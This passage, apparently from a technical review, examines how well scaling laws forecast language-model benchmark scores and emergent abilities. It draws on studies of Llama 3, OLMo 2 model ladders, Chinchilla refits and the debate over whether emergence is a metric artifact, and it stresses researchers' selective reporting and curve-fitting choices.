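Meta used this approach for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained small models with up to 10^22 FLOP of compute and measured how much probability each one gave to the correct answers in ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It extrapolated the trend in that probability to the large model's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, then used an S-shaped curve to convert the result into a forecast of accuracy, which was slightly too low.

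This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The four orders of magnitude that Meta cites apply only to the first step of the method. For the second step, Meta added models from the older Llama 2 family, which had used much more compute than the small models and so showed the upper part of the S-curve. Meta says the method can forecast a score before training, but it does not say that anyone recorded this forecast in advance. It shows the result for one benchmark and gives no figure for the error.

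In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted the scores of two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and published their errors for eight tasks. They based the predictions on a "ladder" of 16 small models, which combined four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters with four amounts of training text. Training the whole ladder took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the two target models. The larger target used about 200 times as much compute as the ladder's largest training run.

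The researchers tried three versions of the loss that connects the two steps: the loss on the correct answer, a loss that also accounted for the probability the model gave to wrong answers, and the loss on C4, a large collection of English web pages not tied to any particular task. The table gives the absolute errors in percentage points, first for the 7-billion model and then for the 13-billion model. The averages are calculated from the rows.

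| Task | Correct answer only | Correct and wrong answers | General web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 / 0.3 | 9.0 / 10.4 | 1.1 / 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 / 2.1 | 5.9 / 8.7 | 3.7 / 4.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 10.4 / 11.1 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 0.9 / 2.5 |
| ARC Easy | 8.0 / 10.0 | 4.5 / 5.4 | 1.0 / 1.7 |
| PIQA | 0.8 / 0.9 | 2.5 / 2.4 | 0.6 / 1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 / 3.5 | 1.9 / 2.0 | 4.2 / 5.2 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 / 1.7 | 0.5 / 0.8 | 3.7 / 4.7 |
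| OpenBookQA | 5.2 / 3.7 | 3.5 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 5.1 |
| Average | 3.8 / 4.2 | 5.1 / 5.3 | 2.0 / 3.5 |

The paper's headline result, errors of about two points or less on four tasks, comes from the first column. The same column contains errors of 10 and 11 points on ARC Challenge, the benchmark Meta had chosen to show. Meta had also used the probability of the correct answer, so a method that looked accurate on that task in one laboratory produced large errors in another.

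The best measure differs from task to task, so an analyst might pick one for each task after seeing the results. Picking the best measures for the 7-billion model gives an average error of 1.0 point on that model, and using the same choices for the 13-billion model gives 2.0 points. Part of the apparent accuracy therefore disappears on a new model, but the error is still lower than with any single measure, so the choices captured some real differences between tasks. OpenBookQA, which has only 500 questions, was an exception, since general web text was the best measure for the smaller model and the worst for the larger one. The comparison between the two models still makes the method look more accurate than it is, because both targets share a ladder and a mix of training data.

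Bhagia and colleagues recommend the first measure despite its higher average error. They argue that MMLU and HellaSwag have far more questions than the other tasks and so give a more reliable comparison. The argument is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the results for both targets.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why these scores are hard to predict. A model gets a multiple-choice question right when it gives the correct option more probability than any wrong one. A forecaster therefore has to predict how much probability the wrong options will get, which cannot be worked out from the loss on the correct answer.

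The second column of the table was an attempt to include it. When the researchers supplied the target model's actual loss, this measure predicted accuracy better than the first one. But the measure varies over such a narrow range that a tiny error in the first step can cause a large one in the second. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, a value of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83 percent accuracy.

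To identify unpredictable tasks in advance, Bhagia and colleagues propose measuring how much the largest small model's loss fluctuates over its last ten saved versions. Across ten tasks, they found a correlation of 0.82 between this fluctuation and the error in the second step for the 7-billion-parameter model. That result depends heavily on one task, Winogrande, which had both the largest fluctuation and the largest error. Without it, the correlation is only about 0.33. The researchers had left Winogrande and another task, BoolQ, out of their main test because results on both were too noisy.

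The question format can also determine whether small models are useful for prediction. The ladder results use a format in which the model rates each answer separately. When the model must choose a letter from a list of options, small models guess at random. Both target models' accuracy in this format stayed at chance early in training, rose rapidly, and then improved slowly. The next section discusses whether such jumps are real. The researchers needed results from the target models themselves to forecast MMLU scores in this format, up to about halfway through training for the smaller model and a quarter of the way for the larger. The errors were only 0.3 and 0.4 points, but the developer had already spent much of the training budget by then.

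### Average scores on 17 selected tasks

Another approach is to predict the average over many tasks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They related the average share of wrong answers, Err, to the loss L on general web text:

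Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are constants. A second formula predicted L from compute and the ratio of training tokens to parameters. Together they gave a forecast for the 6.9-billion model, which used about 20 times as much compute as all the models in the fit combined.

Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored at least 10 percentage points above chance. They wanted to measure signal rather than noise. Because the rule used only small models, it did not select tasks by how well the forecast turned out. But it removed the tasks on which small models had not yet made clear progress, so success on the remaining 17 shows that the method can extend progress that has already begun. The researchers report that adding tasks with near-chance scores does not invalidate their results.

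For a model trained on RedPajama, an open collection of text, the forecast of the average error rate was off by 0.05 percent. For the other two collections, it was off by 0.14 and 2.94 percent. These are relative errors, so if a model gets 40 percent of questions wrong, an error of 2.94 percent is a little more than one percentage point.

Forecasts for single tasks were much worse:

| Training text | HellaSwag | ARC Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | Average of 17 tasks |
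|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 79.58% | 28.96% | 15.01% | 16.80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 25.73% | 5.21% | 14.39% | 8.44% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 81.96% | 26.06% | 16.55% | 1.92% | 2.94% |

On HellaSwag, where models pick the most plausible continuation of a short description, a forecast of a model's error rate could be off by about 80 percent of that rate. If the model got 30 percent of the questions wrong, an error that large would mean a forecast of 54 or 6 percent.

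The average is easier to predict because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If 17 tasks had unrelated errors of similar size, the error in their average would typically be about a quarter of the error on a single task. Averaging helps less when tasks share a source of error, and two of the 17 tasks are versions of HellaSwag, one with worked examples and one without.

The 0.05 percent figure is the best of the three results in the table, so it is not a good guide to the method's normal accuracy. The same method missed by 3.6 percent on a smaller RedPajama model that had trained on far more text. The 0.05 percent result also depended on including a relatively compute-intensive model with 1.4 billion parameters in the fit. When the researchers removed that model, the miss rose to 10.64 percent.

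The team also selected which models to use in the fit. It trained 435 small models, kept those with the lowest loss for their compute, dropped a band of models that did better than the trend, and chose four configurations that followed the overall curve closely. Selecting good training settings is normal, but removing points that lie off a curve makes the curve look more regular. The paper's plot of this step also shows the 1.4- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, so it is unclear whether the team chose the configurations without seeing how these larger models had done.

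A correct prediction of average performance can also hide a large rise on one task and a fall on another. The average may be enough for a developer deciding whether to spend more on training, but someone planning safeguards needs to know whether a particular ability will appear.

### Eighteen smooth curves out of 46

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 tasks and looked at each one separately. They asked whether the score was close to a straight-line function of a simple transformation of the loss, which would make it easy to extrapolate. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, met this description. They sorted the other 28 into five types:

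- On inverse tasks, models got worse as their loss improved.
- On nonmonotonic tasks, the trend changed direction.
- On noisy tasks, models improved, but the results scattered widely.
- On trendless tasks, there was no clear relationship.
- On breakthrough tasks, the score followed an S-shaped curve.

Lourie and colleagues also tested whether the trends depended on the validation text, the common text used to measure loss for models trained on different collections. They compared C4 with a collection of code in 100 programming languages. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on C4, while models trained on C4 looked better when it was measured on code. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 but separated clearly when it was measured on code.

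A likely reason is that RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 very little. A model trained on C4 needs to be stronger overall to reach the same loss on code, so at equal loss it does better on other tasks. This matters most to researchers comparing training data. It is less of a concern for a developer who uses the same data for the small models and the large one, because changing the data used to measure loss would affect all of its models similarly.

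A third comparison used results from another laboratory. Ian Magnusson and colleagues had trained their own models on some of the same text collections and tested them on ten of the same tasks. Three of the ten behaved differently:

- CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first set of results and followed a clean curve in the second. The two teams had used different numbers of answer choices.
- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first set and none in the second, where the models covered too narrow a range of losses.
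- MMLU improved in both, but with different amounts of noise and a different shape.

The comparison also showed that an early version of the testing software used by Gadre and colleagues had incorrect answers for one task, Social IQa, so Lourie and colleagues left that task out of their analysis. Incorrect answers in a test can make a task look unpredictable for reasons unrelated to the models.

Gadre and colleagues describe forecasts of individual tasks as noisy and leave them to future work, so they could reply that they never claimed to predict single tasks. The two sets of findings are compatible. Most single tasks had irregular curves, but the average of a selected group was still fairly predictable. The disagreement is about which result better describes "downstream performance", and that depends on what the forecast is for.

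The 39 percent figure also depends on how Lourie and colleagues sorted the curves. They illustrate the categories with plots but give no numerical limit for a close fit, so another team might classify borderline tasks differently. Reclassifying five tasks could lower the share to 28 percent or raise it to 50 percent.

Whether to count S-shaped curves as irregular is a larger question. Lourie and colleagues do, because it is hard to tell from the lower part of such a curve when the rise will come. Bhagia and colleagues deliberately fit S-shaped curves and predicted scores to within about two points on half of their tasks. More than 18 tasks might qualify if the test were whether any usable curve exists.

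The models' weakness may also have lowered the count. The largest had 6.9 billion parameters, and on tasks such as MMLU they scored close to chance. Flat results from models that cannot do a task are weak evidence of how stronger models will behave. On the other hand, Lourie and colleagues fitted the 18 smooth curves to all the available models instead of fitting them to the small models and testing them on the large ones, so some of the 18 might fail as forecasts.

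Even with this uncertainty, the count shows how easily selective reporting can mislead. Suppose a researcher chooses three of the 46 tasks at random, plots them and reports only the smoothest. The chance that none of the three is smooth is

(28/46) × (27/45) × (26/44) ≈ 0.22

so there is a 78 percent chance of finding at least one smooth curve to report. The chance that all three are smooth is only 5 percent. A reader who sees one good curve cannot tell these cases apart without knowing how many tasks the researcher looked at. The argument does not depend much on the exact classification: with 13 smooth tasks the chance would be 64 percent, and with 23 it would be 88 percent.

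Readers of Meta's single plot for ARC Challenge are in this position. There is no sign that Meta searched for a flattering benchmark, but its paper does not report how the method did on other benchmarks. OpenAI's plot of one of six groups is a milder case, because OpenAI described the other five and admitted the main miss.

### How much choice a fitted curve leaves

Researchers who agree on a task still have to choose how to fit the curve. The Chinchilla scaling law, one of the most influential in the field, shows how much can go wrong at this stage. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. They used three methods. The third fitted the formula

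L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. The ladder for OLMo 2 uses the same formula.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the third method. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 results from the positions and colors of the points in a published figure. Their fit had a loss floor of 1.82, compared with 1.69 in the original. For a model the size of Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens), their formula gives a loss of about 1.97 and the original gives about 1.92. The gap more than doubles as models grow and both curves approach their floors.

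The first sign of a problem was the narrow uncertainty range, 0.454 to 0.455, that Hoffmann and colleagues gave for the exponent that determines how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs. A Chinchilla lead author later explained that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them. The constants had barely moved from their starting values, which made them look far more certain than they were.

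Rounding made the published formula worse. The paper gave the exponent β as 0.28, while the more precise value in its source files was 0.2849. For a typical data set of 100 billion tokens, the rounding raises the data term by about 13 percent.

The two versions also gave different practical advice, with the original third fit implying about 70 training tokens per parameter and the corrected fit about 20. DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20, the ratio its other two methods supported, so the main recommendation survived. Agreement between the three methods protected it better than the precision reported for any one of them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the recommendation held up under various changes to the analysis.

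Most published scaling laws have less support than this. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers, 45 of which fitted a scaling law, but most of the 51 reported no meaningful check of it. Among papers that gave the number of data points, most used fewer than 50, and some as few as four. Most of the surveyed papers trained only models with fewer than a billion parameters.

Li and colleagues then refitted scaling laws to three data sets, changing one decision at a time. They varied the formula, the learning rate (how far training adjusts a model at each step), the range of models, the way of counting parameters, the use of unfinished models, the starting values, the measure of error and the fitting program. Every decision affected the result. The recommended number of tokens per parameter for large models was below 18 when they used only models with at most 18, and above 22 when they used only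 models with at least 22, so in both cases the selection of models largely determined the answer.

The options compared could be combined in about 150,000 ways. Most of these would give similar curves, so the effective number of trials is much smaller, but nobody has estimated it for a typical scaling study.

In one test, they started the fit from the constants in the original Chinchilla paper and got a curve almost identical to the published one. When they searched from thousands of starting points instead, they found a different curve that fit the data better. A researcher who starts a replication from published constants can therefore appear to confirm them.

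More thorough searching does not always solve the problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei used the standard procedure to refit data from four studies, including Llama 3. With 3,125 starting points, the fitting error of the resulting curves was between 2 and 180 percent above the lowest possible. On the Llama 3 data, searching from 32 points gave a better fit than searching from 3,125.

*Small-Scale Experiments* argues instead that scaling laws seem unreliable in small models mainly because researchers do not tune the training settings well enough. It fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. With only 4 or 16 combinations of settings tried at each size, no usable law appeared. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. The method of counting parameters made little difference.

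This kind of search differs from backtest overfitting. The researchers try 256 combinations of settings to get better small models, and can then test the resulting curve on a larger model left out of the fit. They would have no such test if they tried 256 curves and kept the one that matched a known result. Small models also make careful tuning practical, since one training run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million.

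Even with good tuning, some conclusions depend on the formula. The researchers compared two versions of the transformer, the standard design for language models, that differ in where they place a step called normalization. When they fitted each version with its own loss floor, the curves implied that the second would eventually overtake the first at sizes beyond those tested. When they used a shared floor, the first stayed ahead. Both approaches fitted the held-out model about equally well, so they could not tell from the data which ranking was right. They recommend comparing such curves near the tested sizes.

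## Emergent abilities and the methods said to predict them

A forecaster can extrapolate a performance curve only if scores already improve with size among small models. On some tasks they seem not to, and small models score no better than guessing until a larger one does well. Researchers call this emergence, and it is the hardest case for a forecasting method.

### What counted as emergence in 2022

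An ability is usually called emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, a definition from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). On a plot of score against training compute, the score stays flat near chance and then clearly rises. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this definition but notes that researchers dispute how sudden the rise is.

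Most of the examples used few-shot prompting, in which a model sees a few solved problems before the question and gets no further training. On short arithmetic problems, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, as did versions of Google's LaMDA with fewer than 68 billion. No GPT-3 model beat chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times as much compute.

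Wei and colleagues looked for more cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Two of them sorted 210 tasks by hand. They listed 67 as emergent, 25 with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. They set no numerical limit for "near-random" because they thought any limit would be just as subjective. They also listed 45 tasks on which no model beat chance and called them candidates for future emergence. That list was the closest the paper came to a forecast, but it gave no scale or date at which any task would emerge.

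The scale at which an ability appeared depended on the model as well as the task. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, although both were larger and had used more training compute. Whether a task was labeled emergent could also depend on the version of the test. TruthfulQA is among the paper's eight plotted examples of emergence, but the BIG-Bench version is on its list of tasks where scores did not correlate with scale.

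Some of the suddenness came from having few models to plot. According to the paper, the two largest GPT-3 models differed by a factor of 14 in training compute, and the two largest Chinchilla models by a factor of 66. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on 57 subjects, the smaller Chinchilla model scored near chance and the larger far above it. A score that rose steadily between the two would have produced the same plot.

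### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many jumps come from the metric. They assumed that a model's loss on each token falls smoothly as a power law in its number of parameters N. The chance of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so p rises smoothly towards 1. If a task counts an answer as correct only when all K tokens are right, and errors are independent, the score is about p^K. The expected number of wrong tokens is K(1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens, the two measures behave very differently:

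| Chance of getting each token right | Expected wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

For a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the share of fully correct answers from 11 to 60 percent. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. At 0.60 per token, a model has a better than even chance of getting none of 100 questions right, so a small but real ability can show up as a score of zero. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent, as the formula assumes, but it reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

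"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers turned the jumps into gradual improvements. Keeping the strict metric but adding many more questions showed that even the smallest model beat chance. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer at roughly the rate expected if the model has the same independent chance of getting each token right.

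The BIG-Bench analysis had to rely mostly on published scores. It used an existing emergence score, which divides a model family's total range of scores by the typical step from one model to the next. A family that scores 2, 3, 2, 3 and 40 percent gets an emergence score of 38, while one that climbs evenly from 2 to 40 percent gets 4. High emergence scores appeared under at most 5 of 39 metrics. Among the cases labeled emergent by hand in Wei's work, more than 92 percent used either exact string match or multiple-choice grade.

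The 92 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. If nearly every task used them, they would account for nearly every jump whatever the cause. Rescoring the same answers gives better evidence. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer. They also produced apparent jumps in image classifiers that improved smoothly on single pictures, by counting a success only when the model classified several pictures in a row correctly.

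Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the choice of metric explains sudden jumps in score. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved while the ordinary score was still flat. But they thought the metric could not be the whole explanation, partly because three text-generation tasks jumped even under metrics that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues weakened this argument by showing in simulations that two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, can also turn a small change in token errors into a large change in score.

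Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says only that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it allows that language models may still have real ones. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also thought the work left room for real emergence.

### Selection on both sides

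Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that some jumps were chance findings in a very large search. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and 10 model families. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at around a million, but these figures multiply to 88,000. Even that is too high as a count of trials, because each task uses only some of the metrics and models of similar strength tend to succeed on the same tasks.

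Luck probably explains only a small part of the list. If one task in twenty looked emergent by chance, about ten of the 210 tasks would be on the list, not 67. The evidence for individual tasks is weaker, especially when the test is small. The logical arguments task, one of the six that Wei and colleagues examined most closely, has 32 questions, so a score near 25 percent has a standard error of nearly eight percentage points.

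Schaeffer and colleagues also chose their smooth metrics after the fact, by picking tasks with known jumps and looking for measures that should remove them. They did not invent the measures for this purpose, though, and they tested a prediction from their formula about answer length on newly collected answers, which is stronger evidence than a retrospective fit. But they drew their curves through models that already existed and did not use small models to forecast a larger one. A curve that is smooth through past results may still bend at the next model.

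### Jumps that survive a smooth metric

Later researchers found jumps in performance that remained when the metric changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tested saved versions of its models on MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all improved abruptly once training loss fell below a certain level. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found the same on MMLU and CommonsenseQA with a measure based on probability. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) rescored 56 models with a variant of the Brier score. Performance on a set of Persian questions now rose smoothly, but performance on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply.

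All three teams used MMLU, so their results are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. But they show that a jump can remain even with a continuous metric. A likely reason comes from *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, a 2024 study of multiple-choice scores by Schaeffer and other colleagues.

On ARC Challenge, the log probability a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write, tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90 percent of questions. Counting only the probability given to the listed options lowered that share to 40 percent. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, but converting it to accuracy weakened the correlation with compute further. Other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

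Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict from the probability a model gives the correct answer, because it also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has the whole 0.6. Averaging over many questions does not cancel these effects. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so using it does not solve the problem, even though it is continuous.

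The answer format may explain part of the MMLU jump, since the small models in the OLMo 2 ladder improved when they rated each answer separately but did no better than chance when they had to choose a letter. Learning to choose the right letter is a real change in what a model can do, and any measure based on the letters will show it. But a forecaster who had used the separate ratings could have seen the underlying knowledge grow.

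*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability is still emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail metric but rises smoothly under a finer one. For forecasting, the answer depends on what the forecaster needs to know. Snell and colleagues point out that the metric that matters in practice may itself be pass or fail. A program that almost works may be useless, and a smooth curve of partial-credit scores helps only if the forecaster can convert it into a date or scale at which the program will run.

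Other recent work does not dismiss emergence either. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of pass-or-fail metrics but reports abrupt changes in continuous measurements taken inside small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling without eliminating it, which is consistent with the finding by Lourie and colleagues that only 39 percent of tasks scaled smoothly.

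### Finetuning small models to move the jump

Snell and colleagues tried to locate a jump using only models that had not reached it. They relied on finetuning, which is extra training on examples of one task. A finetuned model starts to succeed at a weaker stage of its original training than an unmodified one, and more examples move the starting point earlier. The method traces this shift backwards:

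1. Take saved versions of a small model from different points in its training, all with near-chance scores under few-shot prompting.
2. Finetune each version on several amounts of task data, D.
3. Describe each set of scores as a flat line that bends upwards: score = B + A·max(E − L, 0). L is the loss before finetuning, and E is the loss at which the rise begins.
4. Fit the movement of the bend with E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C.
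5. Extend that curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the forecast loss at which an unmodified model will start to succeed.

The team fitted the method to a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The forecasts for all four tasks fell within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the observed bend, the team's threshold for success. The team also estimated how far ahead the method works by leaving out later versions of the small model. The method could forecast the jump with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 2.3 times less on CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

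These are backtests on known jumps. Snell and colleagues chose the four benchmarks because large models had already succeeded on them. They used the same tasks to compare two formulas for E(D) and four end points for the extrapolation. Their preferred settings were generally the most accurate, though the end point made little difference within a reasonable range. The reported distances are also somewhat favorable because they counted the earliest successful forecast. On GSM8K, a later forecast that used more data narrowly missed the limit.

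The tests measured how accurately the method predicts where a jump occurs, but not how often it would predict a jump that never comes. Measuring that would have required tasks on which the larger models stayed at chance. A useful baseline would have been to guess that every jump occurs at slightly more compute than the best small model used. That guess might have done fairly well over distances of two to four times the compute.

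The researchers also tested the method on two series of OpenLLaMA models trained on different text. It correctly predicted that the second series would start to succeed on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, and both forecasts were within the limit. This supports the method on new models, but the test covered only one benchmark, and the outcome was already available.

Snell and colleagues also made one forecast whose outcome was still unknown. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16 percent of APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, on their first attempt. Snell and colleagues forecast that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The forecast assumes the same training data, so success by a later model trained on other data would not test it. A gap of only 0.15 nats separated the 70-billion-parameter model from the forecast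 size of 325 billion, so at that scale an error within the 0.1-nat limit could still be a large error in model size.

### Measuring very small success rates

Another approach is to detect progress while success rates are still very low. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had models answer each question repeatedly until they got it right once or twice, up to a limit of 100,000 attempts. They estimated the chance of success by dividing the number of successes by the number of attempts. This let them measure success rates as low as one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

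They then fitted the formula exp(−cN^(−α)), which has the same form as the exact-match formula above. They trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast one with 2.4 billion, 1.6 times as large as the biggest model in the fit. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so the 2.4-billion model used about 2.6 times as much compute.

The team did this for two series of models, one trained on code and one on a mix of code and other text. They tried both a single curve for the whole task and a separate curve for each question. The relative errors below are calculated from their published success rates.

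| Task and series | Actual success rate | Error with one curve per task | Error with one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 9.3% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixed | 4.28% | 21.3% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, mixed | 0.35% | 9.0% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed | 0.26% | 8.7% | 19.3% |

The paper's abstract gives the error as 0.05 percent, the smallest of the eight errors, whose median is about 9 percent. The same version of the method had an error of 2.9 percent on the same benchmark when the training text changed.

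Of the three tasks, only Emoji Movie, in which a model names a film from a string of emoji, is on Wei's list of emergent abilities. It is also the task on which separate curves made the forecast worse. The target model succeeded at it only about once in 400 attempts. Hu and colleagues forecast a small rise in a small success rate, which is useful as an early signal, but they did not forecast the later jump to competence. They say that they fitted the tasks that display emergence and did not predict them.

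The method also cannot be used for multiple-choice tests, because guessing among four options already succeeds 25 percent of the time, which hides any small improvement. This excludes MMLU, where jumps have been hardest to explain away.

Hu and colleagues examined eight more tasks and found that progress on five of them accelerated faster than their formula allows. They proposed that a model may contain two mechanisms for the same task, with the better one taking over as the model grows. A formula based on this idea fitted more closely, but it has twice as many constants and they chose it after seeing the curves. Wei and colleagues had labelled the BIG-Bench task that contains these eight as smoothly improving, so the two definitions of emergence can disagree about the same task.

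### Loss thresholds and broken power laws

Du and colleagues responded to the dispute by defining emergence in terms of training loss instead of model size. In their definition, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Loss is a better measure than size because a small model trained for a long time can match a larger one trained briefly. Anyone who knows the loss threshold for a task can use an ordinary scaling law to estimate the compute a model will need to reach it.

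However, Du and colleagues took their threshold from models that had already crossed it, so they already knew the outcome for those tasks. The definition does not provide a threshold for a task that every model still fails, and Snell's method is meant to supply one.

A known threshold may not carry over to new models either. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities as long as their training data stay the same, but developers usually change the data from one generation to the next. In Snell's comparison of the two OpenLLaMA series, the change in data moved the point where scores began to rise on both MMLU and CommonsenseQA, even though the team measured every model's loss on the same text.

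Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a more flexible curve, the broken power law, which joins several power laws at points called breaks, where the slope changes. In this model, a jump is a real change in the trend. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some jumps could be real in this sense while others result from the metric.

Such a curve can describe a jump well once there are data on both sides of it. But each break adds constants for its position, sharpness and change in slope, and data from before the break contain little or no information about them. A forecaster can also add breaks until the curve fits almost any set of past results.

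### Curves split by question difficulty

Wu and Lo looked for changes in scores that a flat average could hide. They grouped each task's questions by how well the weaker models had done on them, then plotted each group separately. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. At first these opposite changes roughly cancelled, so the average stayed flat until both groups began to improve.

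Their forecasting method fits one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, averages the two, and converts the result to accuracy. They tested it on MMLU, arithmetic and Persian questions, each time fitting it to models too small to show the jump in accuracy and comparing the forecast with the accuracy of larger models. On their plots, the method captured the rise on MMLU, which a standard S-shaped curve missed. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve also gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration.

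Wu and Lo knew every outcome when they designed their method, and that knowledge affected the design. They placed the start of each jump by hand after looking at the full plot, at between about 3 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Someone forecasting from the weaker models alone would not have known where to stop fitting. Wu and Lo also chose the curve shapes based on the patterns they had observed, using a quadratic for hard questions and a fifth-degree polynomial for easy ones.

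The choice of polynomial matters because scores on the easy questions turned upwards at about the point where the fitting data ended. The data therefore contained little of the final rise, and the polynomial had to supply much of it. A fifth-degree curve has six constants and can swing steeply up or down just beyond its data. Wu and Lo justified their choice with an earlier theory that test performance can improve, worsen and improve again as models grow. The theory is a reason to expect another rise, but it does not determine when the rise begins or how steep it is.

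The sorting may also have created part of the pattern. Wu and Lo used the same weaker models to decide which questions were easy and to draw the curves. One of their "easiest" MMLU questions is what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The weaker models may have scored well on it partly by luck. If so, slightly stronger models would do worse on it before they learned the fact. A cleaner test would use half of the weaker models to sort the questions and the other half to draw the curves.

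### One training run or many

Zhao and colleagues offer another reason why some jumps persist under a smooth metric. They compared training runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as a model's starting values. On some tasks the results formed two clusters, as some runs learned the task and others failed. Greater scale changed the share of runs that succeeded. Lourie and colleagues cite this work when discussing improvements that remain "stubbornly emergent".

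A gradual rise in the chance of learning a task can look like a sudden jump in ability. Suppose, as an invented example, that models of five increasing sizes have a 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent chance of learning a task. A model that learns it scores 80 percent, and one that does not scores 25 percent. Averaged over many runs, the score rises evenly with size from 30.5 to 74.5 percent. But if a developer trains only one model of each size, each score will be either 25 or 80 percent. The developer has a 57 percent chance of seeing a single clean jump, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes.

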